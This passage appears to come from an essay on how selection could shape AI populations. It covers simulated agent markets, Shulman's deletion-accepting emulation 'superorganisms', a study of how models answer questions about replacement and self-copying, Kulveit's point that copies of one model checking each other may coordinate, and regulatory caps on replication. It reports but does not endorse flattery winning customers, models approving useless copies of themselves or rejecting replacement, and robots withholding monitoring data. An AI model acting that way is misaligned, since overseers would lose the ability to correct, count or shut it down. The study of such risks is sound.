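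Human choice still makes a difference, because people can examine a trait and reject it. A developer who withdraws a model for lying to customers selects against lying, but one who withdraws a model for losing money may be selecting for or against traits that nobody has examined. Poultry breeders controlled all reproduction, but when they picked the individual hens that laid best, they still risked breeding more aggressive birds.

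An experiment with language models produced a similar effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model weights and differed only in their prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, software replaced it with a new agent. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

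In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so they needed to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In another, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for every token they produced (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third, the software randomly chose the parents and the two agents it removed each round.

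| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although that market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. The model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working, which takes more tokens, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. The changes under random removal were not statistically significant, but they went in the opposite direction, so a bias in the rewriting is unlikely to explain the collapse. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

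The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and length were linked, and a real customer would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The risk is greater with traits that customers cannot easily see, or that they like in the short term.

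Commercial competition could select for such traits even if people authorised every copy. Suppose two AI assistants have 1,000 customers each, and one tells people they are right slightly more often. If it keeps 90% of its customers each year while the other keeps 80%, and neither gains new ones, its share of their combined customers rises from half to about three-quarters in ten years. Its developer then has reason to run more copies of it and to base the next model on it, even if nobody intended it to flatter people.

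Boudry would call this domestication because customers do the choosing. He is right that it differs from blind evolution, since people can change what they select for. Muir greatly reduced deaths among his hens by selecting whole cages, but he controlled every cage in his experiment. A developer controls only its own models, and if it makes them less flattering, it may lose customers to a developer that does not. Hendrycks's point about competition therefore holds despite the objection that humans control AI reproduction, although it supports a narrower conclusion than his. Competition can favour traits that no developer wants, but these need not include a drive to escape or dominate. *The Selfish Machine* and Hendrycks both treat the market informally, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that its mathematical model omits selection through the organisations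 that develop and deploy AI.

### Testing for evolvability

The line between breeding and an ecosystem is of little use to regulators unless they can tell when a system is approaching it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties. The market that charged for tokens had some of these properties.

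| Property to assess | In the token market |
|---|---|
| Systems create new copies by themselves | No, the experimenters' software created them |
| Changes persist and pass to later systems | Yes, in the prompts |
| Something produces new variants | Yes, a language model rewrote the prompts |
| Some variants do better than others | Yes, costly agents went bankrupt |
| Systems can act on the outside world | No, agents could only submit answers |

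Three properties were enough for the prompts to evolve. The experimenters could stop the process whenever they liked because the other two were missing. Counting properties would not show which ones allow evolution and which ones affect whether people can stop it.

Rana and Singh say that such assessments are urgent because of recent work on Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. These revisions change one system without adding another, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Natural selection can act only if different versions also exist side by side and some multiply more than others.

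Rana and Singh propose rules for release decisions, such as barring systems from acquiring cloud computing independently or deploying themselves without supervision, and requiring digital signatures that let developers revoke a variant. These rules are mostly prohibitions and safeguards, and the proposal gives no numerical level at which a system becomes evolvable.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models. If developers also counted the copies of each version, they could check whether any trait they had measured was associated with leaving more descendants, though they would miss unmeasured traits. In the token market, this check could have shown that inaccurate agents were multiplying while most answers were still no worse than at the start.

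## How AI systems could join into one individual

Writers have considered two ways AI systems could go through a transition in individuality. Copies of one system might combine, as cells did in the first multicellular bodies, or different kinds of partners might, such as a person and an AI system. AI systems could also evolve without joining together, as most bacteria do. Nearly everything written about the two routes is argument. The main exception is an experiment on how language models answer questions about being replaced and copied.

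### Copies that accept deletion

The fullest account of how copies might combine is Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which predates present-day language models. It considers emulations, software models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to do the same work as the original person. Nobody has made one, but if somebody did, a computer could copy it like any other program. Shulman asks which groups of emulations would prosper if they had to compete.

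Shulman first points out that people work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. The employer would then delete the copy and use the computing power for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new state after the emulation had learned what it needed, and start the copies from there.

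Deletion would also speed up training. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest. The same approach would work for software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would probably do harm, so the experiments would be practical only if the employer could delete the failures. These improvements could accumulate, unlike the gain from working at peak performance.

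Many emulations would presumably object to being deleted, but Shulman expects that some would not. An emulation might regard a copy made the night before as itself, so that deletion would be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. Other emulations might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

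Competition then favours these groups. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another copy, so wages fall and the price of computing rises until the two meet. Suppose both settle at $10 an hour. If a lineage that accepts deletion can produce $12 of work an hour, it can offer $11 for the same computer and still profit, and an emulation that earns $10 can no longer afford the computer it runs on. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would probably make up most of the population in an unregulated market, and he doubts that regulation would last if countries were competing.

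A superorganism could also limit its own reproduction. If an improved emulation copied itself without restraint, wages would fall and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little from it. Members with shared aims could limit their copying without a court to enforce a patent. Honeybee workers also limit their reproduction, but largely because other workers eat their eggs.

### Resetting copies to a saved state

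Copies start out alike, but different experiences could give them different values. To prevent this, Shulman proposes examining one saved state exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, then running copies from that state for only a short time before deleting them.

Suppose a group has 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of acquiring different aims. If they all keep running, about 950 will have changed after 1,000 hours. If the operator instead replaces every copy at the end of each hour, about one will change each hour, and it will be deleted with the rest.

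Resetting resembles a biological bottleneck because it makes the parts begin alike. But an animal goes through its single-cell stage only once, at the start of its life, and mutations then accumulate in its cells, whereas an operator can reset the parts repeatedly while the whole keeps running. The saved state also serves as a germline, which AI systems otherwise lack, because every copy comes from it and a copy's changes enter it only if someone saves them.

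When a body grows through a bottleneck, from a single fertilised egg, a harmful mutation in the egg reaches every cell, and selection can remove it because bodies without it do better. When AI copies are reset to a saved state, a flaw in that state also reaches every copy, but selection can remove it only if rival groups use different saved states. If there is just one group, its safety depends on tests, which can miss rare failures.

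A reset also leaves in place whatever it doesn't erase, such as any notes that AI copies have written for later copies to read. A copy whose aims have changed might use these notes to pass the change on before it is deleted. Erasing the notes would prevent this, but it would also erase anything useful the copies had learned. The operator could instead save a new state that includes the learning, but would then have to test that state from scratch.

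### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman cites, replied in 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that copies of one emulation would coordinate somewhat more easily, but doubts that this would produce units much larger than present-day organisations.

Hanson's objection about innovation is that copies doing different jobs will adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. Suppose one copy becomes an expert in tax law and another in bridge design. An employer who always returns to a single central emulation has to settle for one that is fairly good at both jobs but may be much worse at each than the specialist.

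This objection is weaker for present AI models. The same model can draft a contract and write software, and its developer can train it on many tasks at once. Copies can also record much of what they learn as text or code for other copies to use. The problem remains when developers train the weights of one version for law and another for engineering, because combining the two may lose some of what each gained.

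Hanson also questions whether a large system can keep its values aligned without much effort. He thinks Shulman imagines values as something like a small file that every part of the system can share. But values may not separate easily from the rest of a mind, and parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. This concern applies well to AI models, whose aims aren't stored in a separate file either. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, selection for short answers also made the agents much less accurate.

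Hanson proposes property rights, contracts and trade in place of shared values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its costs. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from outsiders, so applying the same rules among their members would add little expense.

Contracts of this kind suit parties that own things and want to continue existing. They have little use among present AI copies, because a company can stop its copies without their agreement. This also removes a step from Shulman's argument. If every company can already delete copies freely, models that accept deletion have no competitive advantage unless other models become able to resist it. Contracts still matter between companies, whose AI systems may have different owners and aims.

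Hanson bases his objection about scale on the history of organisms and organisations. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Even shared values do not guarantee good coordination. He therefore expects easy copying to produce somewhat larger units, but sees no reason for them to grow to include a whole civilisation. He still expects many workers in the same range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

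That last prediction fits present AI quite well, since developers train a few models at great expense and run many copies of each. But copies of one model work for customers whose interests conflict. For example, one copy may negotiate a price for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. A model can therefore have far more copies than any group of them that shares an aim, which supports Hanson's doubts about scale.

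### What language models say about replacement

Shulman's argument requires copies that will accept replacement. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's acceptance depends on what it has learned "I" means. They trained five models on dialogues that defined "I" in one of several ways, for example as the model's weights or as the single running process. Each definition had 1,200 dialogues, none of which expressed wishes or called anything good or bad.

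The researchers then asked the models to make choices in hypothetical situations. In one, an operator would shut down the current system and give its work to a replacement. In another, the operator would make an extra copy with no practical use. The table gives average results for the original models, which had no added definition, and three of the trained versions.

| What "I" refers to | Identical copy is "me" | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement | Approves an extra copy of itself |
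|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The results support Shulman's idea that a system's view of its own identity could affect whether it accepts deletion. Models that identified with their weights were more willing to be replaced by a copy, but they were also more than three times as likely as untrained models to approve a useless copy. This suggests a difficulty for his superorganisms, which need members that accept replacement without favouring unlimited copying.

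These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and the models could not act on them. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Do identical weights make copies full relatives?

A skin cell and a nerve cell in the same body look and behave differently, but they carry the same genes, so their relatedness is 1. By this analogy, AI copies with identical weights might also have a relatedness of 1, even if their instructions and memories differ.

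Copies with the same weights are fully related only if later copies inherit nothing except the weights. When later copies also inherit prompts and memories, two systems with the same weights can pass on different things. All 20 agents in each simulated market had identical weights, but selection changed the population because new agents inherited their prompts from successful ones. Resetting every copy to the same prompt and memory would bring them closer to full relatedness.

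Even full relatedness would not make AI copies cooperate as cells do. Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour selection favours over generations, and an animal's cells cooperate because their ancestors went through that selection. Two new copies of an AI model have no such history. They cooperate if their training and instructions lead them to, and if one acts for a buyer and the other for a seller, they will bargain against each other despite having the same weights.

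The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit questions whether the weights are the right thing to compare. His 2025 essay *The Pando Problem* is named after a quaking aspen grove in Utah that could be counted as one tree or as about 47,000. Kulveit argues that AI systems are at least as hard to count. In humans, a body, a mind and a set of motives normally go together, but in AI systems they don't have to.

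The individual could be a single conversation, with its own history and end. It could also be the weights, a family of models that keeps the same name and a similar character through many updates, or the character itself. Kulveit points out that one set of weights can produce both a helpful character and a devious one, and that developers could probably recreate a character in a different model by training that model on enough examples. Grouping AIs by weights might therefore pick out different individuals than grouping them by character.

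Kulveit also suggests that similar AI systems could coordinate without communicating. A system that predicts how others like it will act may treat that prediction as a reason to act the same way. He compares this to holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence, which is difficult to do for real because one brain controls both sides. If he is right, a safety scheme that uses one copy of a model to check another may be less reliable than it looks. He offers the comparison to improve people's intuitions, and it does not show how often AI copies would cooperate this way.

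### When a fleet would reproduce

Copies of an AI model can coordinate closely without becoming an individual in the evolutionary sense. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies as a fleet, with different roles and a shared memory. If the company adds 1,000 more copies, the fleet has grown. It has reproduced only if a second fleet starts from the first and inherits some of its organisation, such as the way it divides work. For selection to act on fleets, those with better organisation would also have to leave more daughter fleets.

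A transition in individuality would also require the copies to stop reproducing outside fleets. At present, anyone with a model's weights and a suitable computer can run a single copy alone. A fleet could therefore be a unit of selection long before its parts lost their independence.

Shulman defines a superorganism by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves, so a group can meet his definition without reproducing as a group. Copies that multiply from one saved state might be a single growing individual, as Janzen considers a field of dandelions to be. The copies would become several individuals if someone founded new groups from different saved states and those groups then competed.

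A fleet can also combine different models. In a law article on identifying the AI system responsible for a harm, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that what people call a single agent is often a collection of instances based on several models. Such a fleet joins unlike partners, and a successful combination would last only if its parts were inherited together.

### Merging two minds

Partners of different kinds could also join by merging their minds. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and Valpola imagine linking two or more brains with artificial connections until each can consciously use what the others know. When surgeons cut the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of a human brain, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and focus of attention. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse operation. They estimate that merging two brains would take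 at least millions of connections, far more than the 96 electrodes in one of the implants they cite.

They think a better method would be an exocortex, an artificial extension that a person's brain would gradually learn to use as part of itself. Connecting two people's exocortices would then connect their minds. The merged mind might have several streams of attention that share one memory. Since brains store memories by changing the connections between neurons, the exocortex would have to combine the changes made by each stream.

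If an economist and a physicist merged, they might notice a link between their fields that neither would have thought to explain to the other. Merging could also reduce conflict within groups. A member whose goals differ from the group's gains by leaving the work to others, but two merged minds could end up with the same desires, and each could check that the other was committed. In bodies and colonies, kinship and policing have a similar effect.

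Merging two people's minds would still not be a transition in individuality, because any children they then had in the usual way would have separate minds. Similarly, a person who developed from two fused embryos does not produce children by fusion. Sotala and Valpola also think cutting the connections could produce two minds again. If the merged mind were software, a computer could copy it whole, and each copy would also be merged. That would be more like the origin of the complex cell, provided the original minds no longer multiplied separately.

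Averaging the weights of two AI models is closer to sexual recombination than to a transition in individuality. It produces a new model that mixes its parents' traits, but the parents don't survive as distinct parts of it, and each can still be copied separately.

### Rainey's inherited devices

Rainey has asked how a human and an AI system could come to reproduce together. He observes that in a fraternal transition, where relatives join, the hard part is explaining how the group reproduces. Once it does, its offspring resemble it because the members are so alike. In an egalitarian transition, where unlike partners join, each partner can already reproduce, but a successful combination breaks up if they separate in every generation. The hard part is then explaining how a pair passes on the combination.

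Rainey thinks a simple law could solve this problem for humans and AI. It would require everyone to own an AI device that learns from its user, and require parents to copy the contents of their devices to new ones for their children. A child would then inherit the parents' genes and an AI system that has learned from the parents. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children than others, those combinations would spread. Parents already choose to pass on old phones with their apps and data.

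The law would be a scaffold, like the reeds that kept the microbial mats apart. At first the AI device would depend on its owner, who could manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people more dependent on their devices, until the arrangement could last without the law. He suggests that inheriting the device from one parent might work best, since mitochondria inherited from both parents would be likely to compete.

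He considers the objection that people have always made and passed on tools, such as hammers, without forming new individuals with them. He answers that an AI system, unlike a hammer, can learn from a person and respond immediately. This is a good reason to think that dependence could develop faster with AI, but the combination of person and AI would still have to last from one generation to the next.

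Software changes many times within a human generation. Suppose a company updates its AI system once a year, and each update preserves 90% of what is still distinctive about a family's device. After 25 years, only about 7% of what was originally distinctive would be left, and the device would be much like any other. The law would have to protect the inherited contents from updates as well as require parents to copy them. Rainey is more concerned about deliberate interference, and warns that a government or religious group could use the system to spread behaviour that served its own interests.

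### Dependence is not enough

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead them to function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. They mainly compare this to the merger of two microbes that formed the complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern the integration of AI.

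*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a commentary on their article, distinguishes whether a human and an AI system form a unit of selection from whether they form a single mind. Either could happen without the other. Many biological groups evolve as units without thinking as one, and a person could share memories and decisions with an AI system without the pair reproducing.

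Shi thinks a single mind would need lasting records of events that both partners could use and revise across many kinds of task. Nobody has shown that humans and AI share such records. Dependence on a tool is common and easy to observe, but it is poor evidence for a new individual in either sense. Someone might be lost without a navigation system, for example, yet the system remains an outside aid.

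### Three routes for humans and AI

Rainey returned to the question in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He uses "autogenic" for transitions in which a lineage produces a new part from within and then incorporates it. AI fits this description because humans made it, unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which came from outside the cell that took it in. Rainey warns that such a transition might be hard to recognise because people would still think of the new part as a tool. He describes three routes by which humans and AI might approach a transition of this kind.

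| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the human–AI pair reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | It lasts and changes through retraining, without offspring of its own | No |
| Reproducing AI | It evolves in separate lineages, which form stable partnerships with humans | It could, if the partners' reproduction became linked |
| Inherited AI | Children receive systems derived from those of their parents | Yes |

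A persistent AI system could greatly affect human evolution. If it influenced where people lived and whom they met, it might change which people or groups had the most children. But only the people would reproduce. The AI system would be part of their surroundings, like a reed that outlasts many generations of mats. Even if a government let people have children only while using a particular AI system, Rainey thinks this would merely approach a transition, since no new human–AI pair would descend from an old one.

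Rainey thinks only reproducing or inherited AI could lead to a new individual, because only then could the human-AI pair itself have parents and offspring. Reproducing AI lineages would bring more conflict, because they could multiply in ways that harmed their human partners. Such partnerships might need policing, sanctions or the freedom to change partners. Inherited AI is the clearest case of an autogenic transition, and Rainey illustrates it with the device law.

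Rainey places present language models on the persistent route, because they change through retraining but do not reproduce independently. Someone who counts each new version or copy as offspring could disagree. Rainey's conclusion about human–AI pairs would still hold, because counting this way would make AI lineages a population of their own without meaning that they reproduce together with people.

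### Companies that could have offspring

Rainey also describes a way companies might reproduce that involves no inheritance within families. Companies differ and compete, but they do not usually produce daughter companies that resemble them, partly because much of what makes a company work is in the heads and habits of its staff. If AI systems held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy those systems to a new site and hire new people to work with them.

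Schönfeldt develops this idea in a short theoretical abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He argues that companies rarely replicate now because training people and transferring a structure are expensive, and that AI agents could soon make replication cheap. Only companies with enough resources would then copy themselves. He describes his results as preliminary.

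Companies could be copied without themselves reproducing. If a chain opened every branch from the same head-office template, an unusually successful branch would have no more descendants than the others. For selection to act among branches, new branches would have to copy the successful ones, including whatever made them different.

The human members would join a company as employees and have their children outside it, so they would keep the ability to reproduce independently, which cells and worker insects lost. A company would pass on its traits mainly through its AI systems, and each new company would recruit its own people. Companies might therefore evolve as units without their human members going through a full transition in individuality. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI systems' routines.

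He compares the possible position of humans with that of mitochondria, which came under the control of a nucleus descended from the other partner. In the theory, the partner that began the association does not necessarily control the result, so having invented AI would not protect humans. The comparison shows that subordination is possible, but not that it is likely. Humans could still refuse to make the laws or build the companies that would start the process.

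## What a cap on the number of copies would favour

Rainey's device law would join humans and AI systems directly. A replication cap might join AI systems to one another as a side effect, if developers responded to it by running larger or more integrated systems. No known experiment has tested how a cap affects AI populations. The simulated market kept its numbers at 20 agents, but it had no uncapped version for comparison and its agents could not combine. The case for such an effect on AI therefore rests on argument, though there is evidence about limits on numbers among animals, bacteria and fishing boats.

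### Proposals to restrict AI replication

Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute. They call for measures that "gate replication" and for treating model variants as genetic material. In a reply to Boudry, they add that regulators should act immediately, before the risk becomes obvious. They are calling for control over copying, which is different from a cap on the number of copies.

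Most other proposals also concern permission. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of a meeting of scientists held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. It would allow an AI system to copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the idea to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

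The World Economic Forum (2025) also says that AI systems must not replicate themselves without authorisation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people support, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It lists a ban on AI that can replicate without human authorisation as a possible example, but doesn't endorse any particular ban. None of these rules would by itself limit the number of copies, because a company could authorise as many as it wanted.

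*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations register every copy of an AI agent when it is created. Software would first check each request to make a copy against a replication policy, because agents can copy themselves too quickly for a person to decide every case. The organisation would shut down each copy once the copy had finished its task. It could also require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they encountered, a weak form of the policing found in honeybees. Legislation would set minimum requirements, and each organisation could make its own policy stricter.

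The closest proposal to a numerical cap concerns physical robots. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) worry that robots able to reproduce through 3D printing and automated assembly might multiply quickly and use up local resources, even if no single robot was dangerous. They propose allowing reproduction only at one or a few centres, where people could count the robots, test new ones, limit daily production, and shut it down in an emergency.

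A limit on how many robots are made each day has a different effect from a limit on how many exist. If a centre makes 10 robots a day and each lasts 100 days, the population levels off at 1,000, or at 2,000 if each lasts 200 days. A limit on production therefore favours robots that last longer, whether or not they are larger.

Eiben and colleagues also expect evolving robots to find ways around the controls. They think robots are very unlikely to learn to reproduce outside the centre, but find it more realistic that some would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. One safeguard would be to make every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. For AI software, the nearest equivalent is computing power.

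No law yet appears to limit how many copies of an AI system may run. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists two binding precedents, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the European Union's AI Act, but does not describe either as restricting replication. Rana and Singh observe that many current frameworks focus on things like a model's intended use, its capabilities and human oversight. Those frameworks can miss the point at which a single system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

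### An illustration with 100 units of computing power

Invented numbers can show what a cap might do. Suppose an AI lineage has 100 units of computing power to divide equally among its copies, and a copy with s units produces:

√(s − 1)

The first unit only keeps the copy running. Each further unit adds to its output, but by less than the one before. With n copies, each has 100/n units, so the lineage's total output is:

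n × √(100/n − 1) = √(n × (100 − n))

Since n and 100 − n add up to 100, their product is largest when they are equal. The best plan is therefore 50 copies of size 2, which produce 1 each and 50 in total. If a cap allows only 10 copies, the best plan is 10 copies of size 10, which produce 3 each and 30 in total. The cap makes the copies five times as large and reduces the lineage's output by 40%.

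How much output the lineage loses depends on the returns to size. Taking the square root of s − 1 means raising it to the power of 0.5. A higher exponent makes large copies more productive, and the best number of copies without a cap is 100 × (1 − exponent).

| Exponent | Best number of copies without a cap | Output without a cap | Output with a cap of 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 54.3 | 19.3 | 64% |
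| 0.5 | 50 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 54.3 | 46.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72.2 | 72.2 | None |

A cap can also change which lineages succeed. The lineages with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally productive without a cap, but with a cap of 10, the second produces 2.4 times as much as the first. If developers built their next models on the more productive lineage, they would be selecting for the ability to make good use of size, even if none of them intended to.

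The exponent for real AI systems surely varies with the task. Answering a million customers at once takes many separate conversations, whereas a difficult proof may benefit more from one system working on it for longer. A cap would have little effect on a lineage that already ran a few very large copies.

A developer also would not necessarily give all its computing power to the copies it was still allowed. Suppose each unit of computing power costs the equivalent of 0.25 units of output. Without a cap, each unit yields 0.5 units of output, so using all 100 is most profitable. With a cap of 10 copies, the most profitable size is 5, and the lineage produces 20. Doubling each copy's size to 10 would add 10 to the lineage's output but cost 12.5. The developer would therefore run larger copies than it did without the cap, but use only half as much computing power.

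### Enlarging, joining and binding

Making each copy larger is the simplest response to a cap. A developer might run a bigger model, or let the same model do more work on each task. This is growth, not a transition in individuality, however large the copy becomes.

Developers might also join separate lineages. Two companies could pool their computing power or merge the weights of their models. Pooling changes who controls the copies but not how they reproduce, and merging weights is more like sexual recombination. Joining two lineages would be a transition only if both stopped reproducing outside the new system.

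A third possibility is to bind many copies into one system that counts once against the cap. In the example, a developer could form 10 systems, each with five copies of size 2. The lineage would again have 50 copies and produce 50, minus the output lost to coordination. Binding would produce more than the 30 from 10 enlarged copies as long as this loss was less than 40%. Hanson's doubts about keeping a large system's values aligned suggest that the loss could be high, and every added part could defect.

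Of the three responses, binding comes closest to a transition. A copy of size 2 running alone would take one of the 10 places and produce 1, while a bound system in the same place could produce nearly 5, so developers would have a reason to stop running copies alone. But the cap would be acting as a scaffold, and that reason would disappear if regulators lifted the cap. Like any fleet, the bound systems would also have to reproduce as wholes before this counted as a transition.

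### Why it matters what the rule counts

The table applies five rules to the lineage in the example, with the original square root.

| Rule | Best plan | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 copies of size 2 | 50 |
| At most 10 copies | 10 copies of size 10 | 30 |
| At most 10 integrated systems | 10 systems of five copies, each copy of size 2 | 50, minus the cost of binding |
| Registration that uses one unit of computing power per copy | 25 copies of size 4 | 35 |
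| At most 60 units of computing power | 30 copies of size 2 | 30 |

Registration adds a fixed cost to each copy, so it favours larger copies even without capping their number. The automatic checks in *Law at the Speed of AI* might cost very little, which would make this effect small. A limit of 60 units of computing power reduces output as much as the cap on copies does, but it leaves the best size unchanged. Regulators who wanted to restrict AI activity without favouring large systems could therefore limit computing power instead.

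A cap on the number of copies per lineage can discourage merging. Two lineages that each have 100 units and an allowance of 10 copies produce 60 between them. If they merged and kept only one allowance, they would have 10 copies of size 20 and produce about 44. The same cap rewards splitting. A developer that divided one 100-unit lineage into two, each with 50 units and 10 copies, would increase its output from 30 to 40.

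To prevent this, regulators would have to decide when a changed model starts a new lineage. Records of descent, like those Rana and Singh propose, would show that two models had a common ancestor. Regulators would still have to decide whether the models should share an allowance, because a strict rule based on descent could put every model a company had built from its earlier ones into a single lineage.

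Existing proposals already treat many copies of an AI system as one for some purposes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a recommendation that an AI system that crosses certain red lines be terminated immediately, "including all copies". This treats the system as the whole set of copies, wherever they run, which makes sense for an emergency shutdown because one surviving copy could produce more. A cap that counted the same way would limit the number of different systems but not the number of copies of each.

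CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a company called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property and make contracts on behalf of any collection of AI systems. It is meant to give the law something to hold responsible, since a court could confiscate its property and AI agents need computing power whatever their goals. The proposal does not include a cap, but if a government capped the number of A-corps, developers could put any number of copies into each one without making them work together.

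A cap on copies would have to define a copy. Arbel and colleagues point out that what appears to be one agent may be several instances. One set of weights loaded on a server can also hold many conversations at once. Developers could respond to a cap on loaded sets of weights by running more conversations on each server, or to a cap on conversations by having the model do more work in each one.

A cap on integrated systems would invite the same kind of evasion, since a developer could declare 1,000 unconnected copies to be one system. A loosely written rule might therefore produce only paperwork. Regulators might respond by counting copies as one system only if they could not run separately. Developers who wanted the lower count would then have to build systems whose parts depended on the whole. This could bring them closer to a real transition, in which the parts lose their independence as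 cells did.

### Fewer and larger offspring

In 1974, the ecologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell modelled how a parent should divide a fixed amount of energy among its offspring. They assumed that larger offspring do better, but that beyond a certain size each further increase helps less. The best size is the one that gives the most offspring fitness per unit of energy. This size does not depend on how much energy the parent has, so a parent with twice as much should have twice as many offspring of the same size.

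The AI example works the same way. Without a cap, the best copy size is 2 units of computing power, whether the lineage has 100 units or 1,000. With a cap of 10 copies, every increase in computing power goes into making the copies larger. At 1,000 units, each copy has 100, and the lineage produces about 99 instead of the 500 it could produce without a cap. If computing power keeps growing while the cap stays the same, the copies will get larger and the lineage will lose more output to the cap.

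In 1991, Barry Sinervo and Paul Licht tested something similar to a cap on the number of eggs in side-blotched lizards. They stopped some of a female's eggs from developing, and the remaining eggs grew larger. Some became too large for her to lay normally. This supports the prediction that a limit on number increases size, and it also shows that other factors can limit that increase. The eggs grew larger because the females' bodies put the available yolk into fewer eggs, not because the lizards had evolved in response to the experiment. A developer could similarly reassign computing power as soon as a cap took effect.

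### Plasmids in bacteria

Many bacteria carry plasmids, DNA molecules that replicate separately from the chromosome. *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* explains why their number per cell stays within limits. Too many plasmids slow the cell's growth, and a cell with too few may produce a daughter cell with none. If each plasmid goes to either daughter at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 12.5% when the dividing cell has four plasmids and 0.2% when it has ten.

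Plasmids carry the genes that limit their own replication, so a mutant can escape the limit. In 2002, Johan Paulsson analysed this as a conflict between two levels of selection. A plasmid that replicates more than its neighbours tends to take over its cell, but cells with too many plasmids lose out to other cells.

Watve, Dahanukar and Watve (2010) simulated this conflict in *Sociobiological Control of Plasmid Copy Number in Bacteria*. A mutant with slightly more copies displaced the original plasmid, and a mutant with still more copies displaced that one. But as copy number rose, the advantage inside the cell levelled off while the harm to the cell kept growing, until the original could invade again. Each type could beat one rival and lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so plasmids with different copy numbers coexisted.

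Restraint can also evolve in a population that starts without it. In simulations for *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, plasmids released substances that inhibit replication but at first did not respond to them. Selection within and between cells then produced plasmids that did respond, which kept their numbers under control. The evidence is no longer only theoretical, since Rossine, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) measured the competition inside cells experimentally in *Intracellular competition shapes plasmid population dynamics*.

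The tendency of longer plasmids to have fewer copies is also well documented. Shahzadi, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating theory and machine learning to reveal determinants of plasmid copy number*, analysed 11,051 plasmids and found that copy number is proportional to length to the power of −0.71. A plasmid ten times as long therefore has about a fifth as many copies, which together contain about twice as much DNA. Length accounts for roughly 63% of the variation in copy number.

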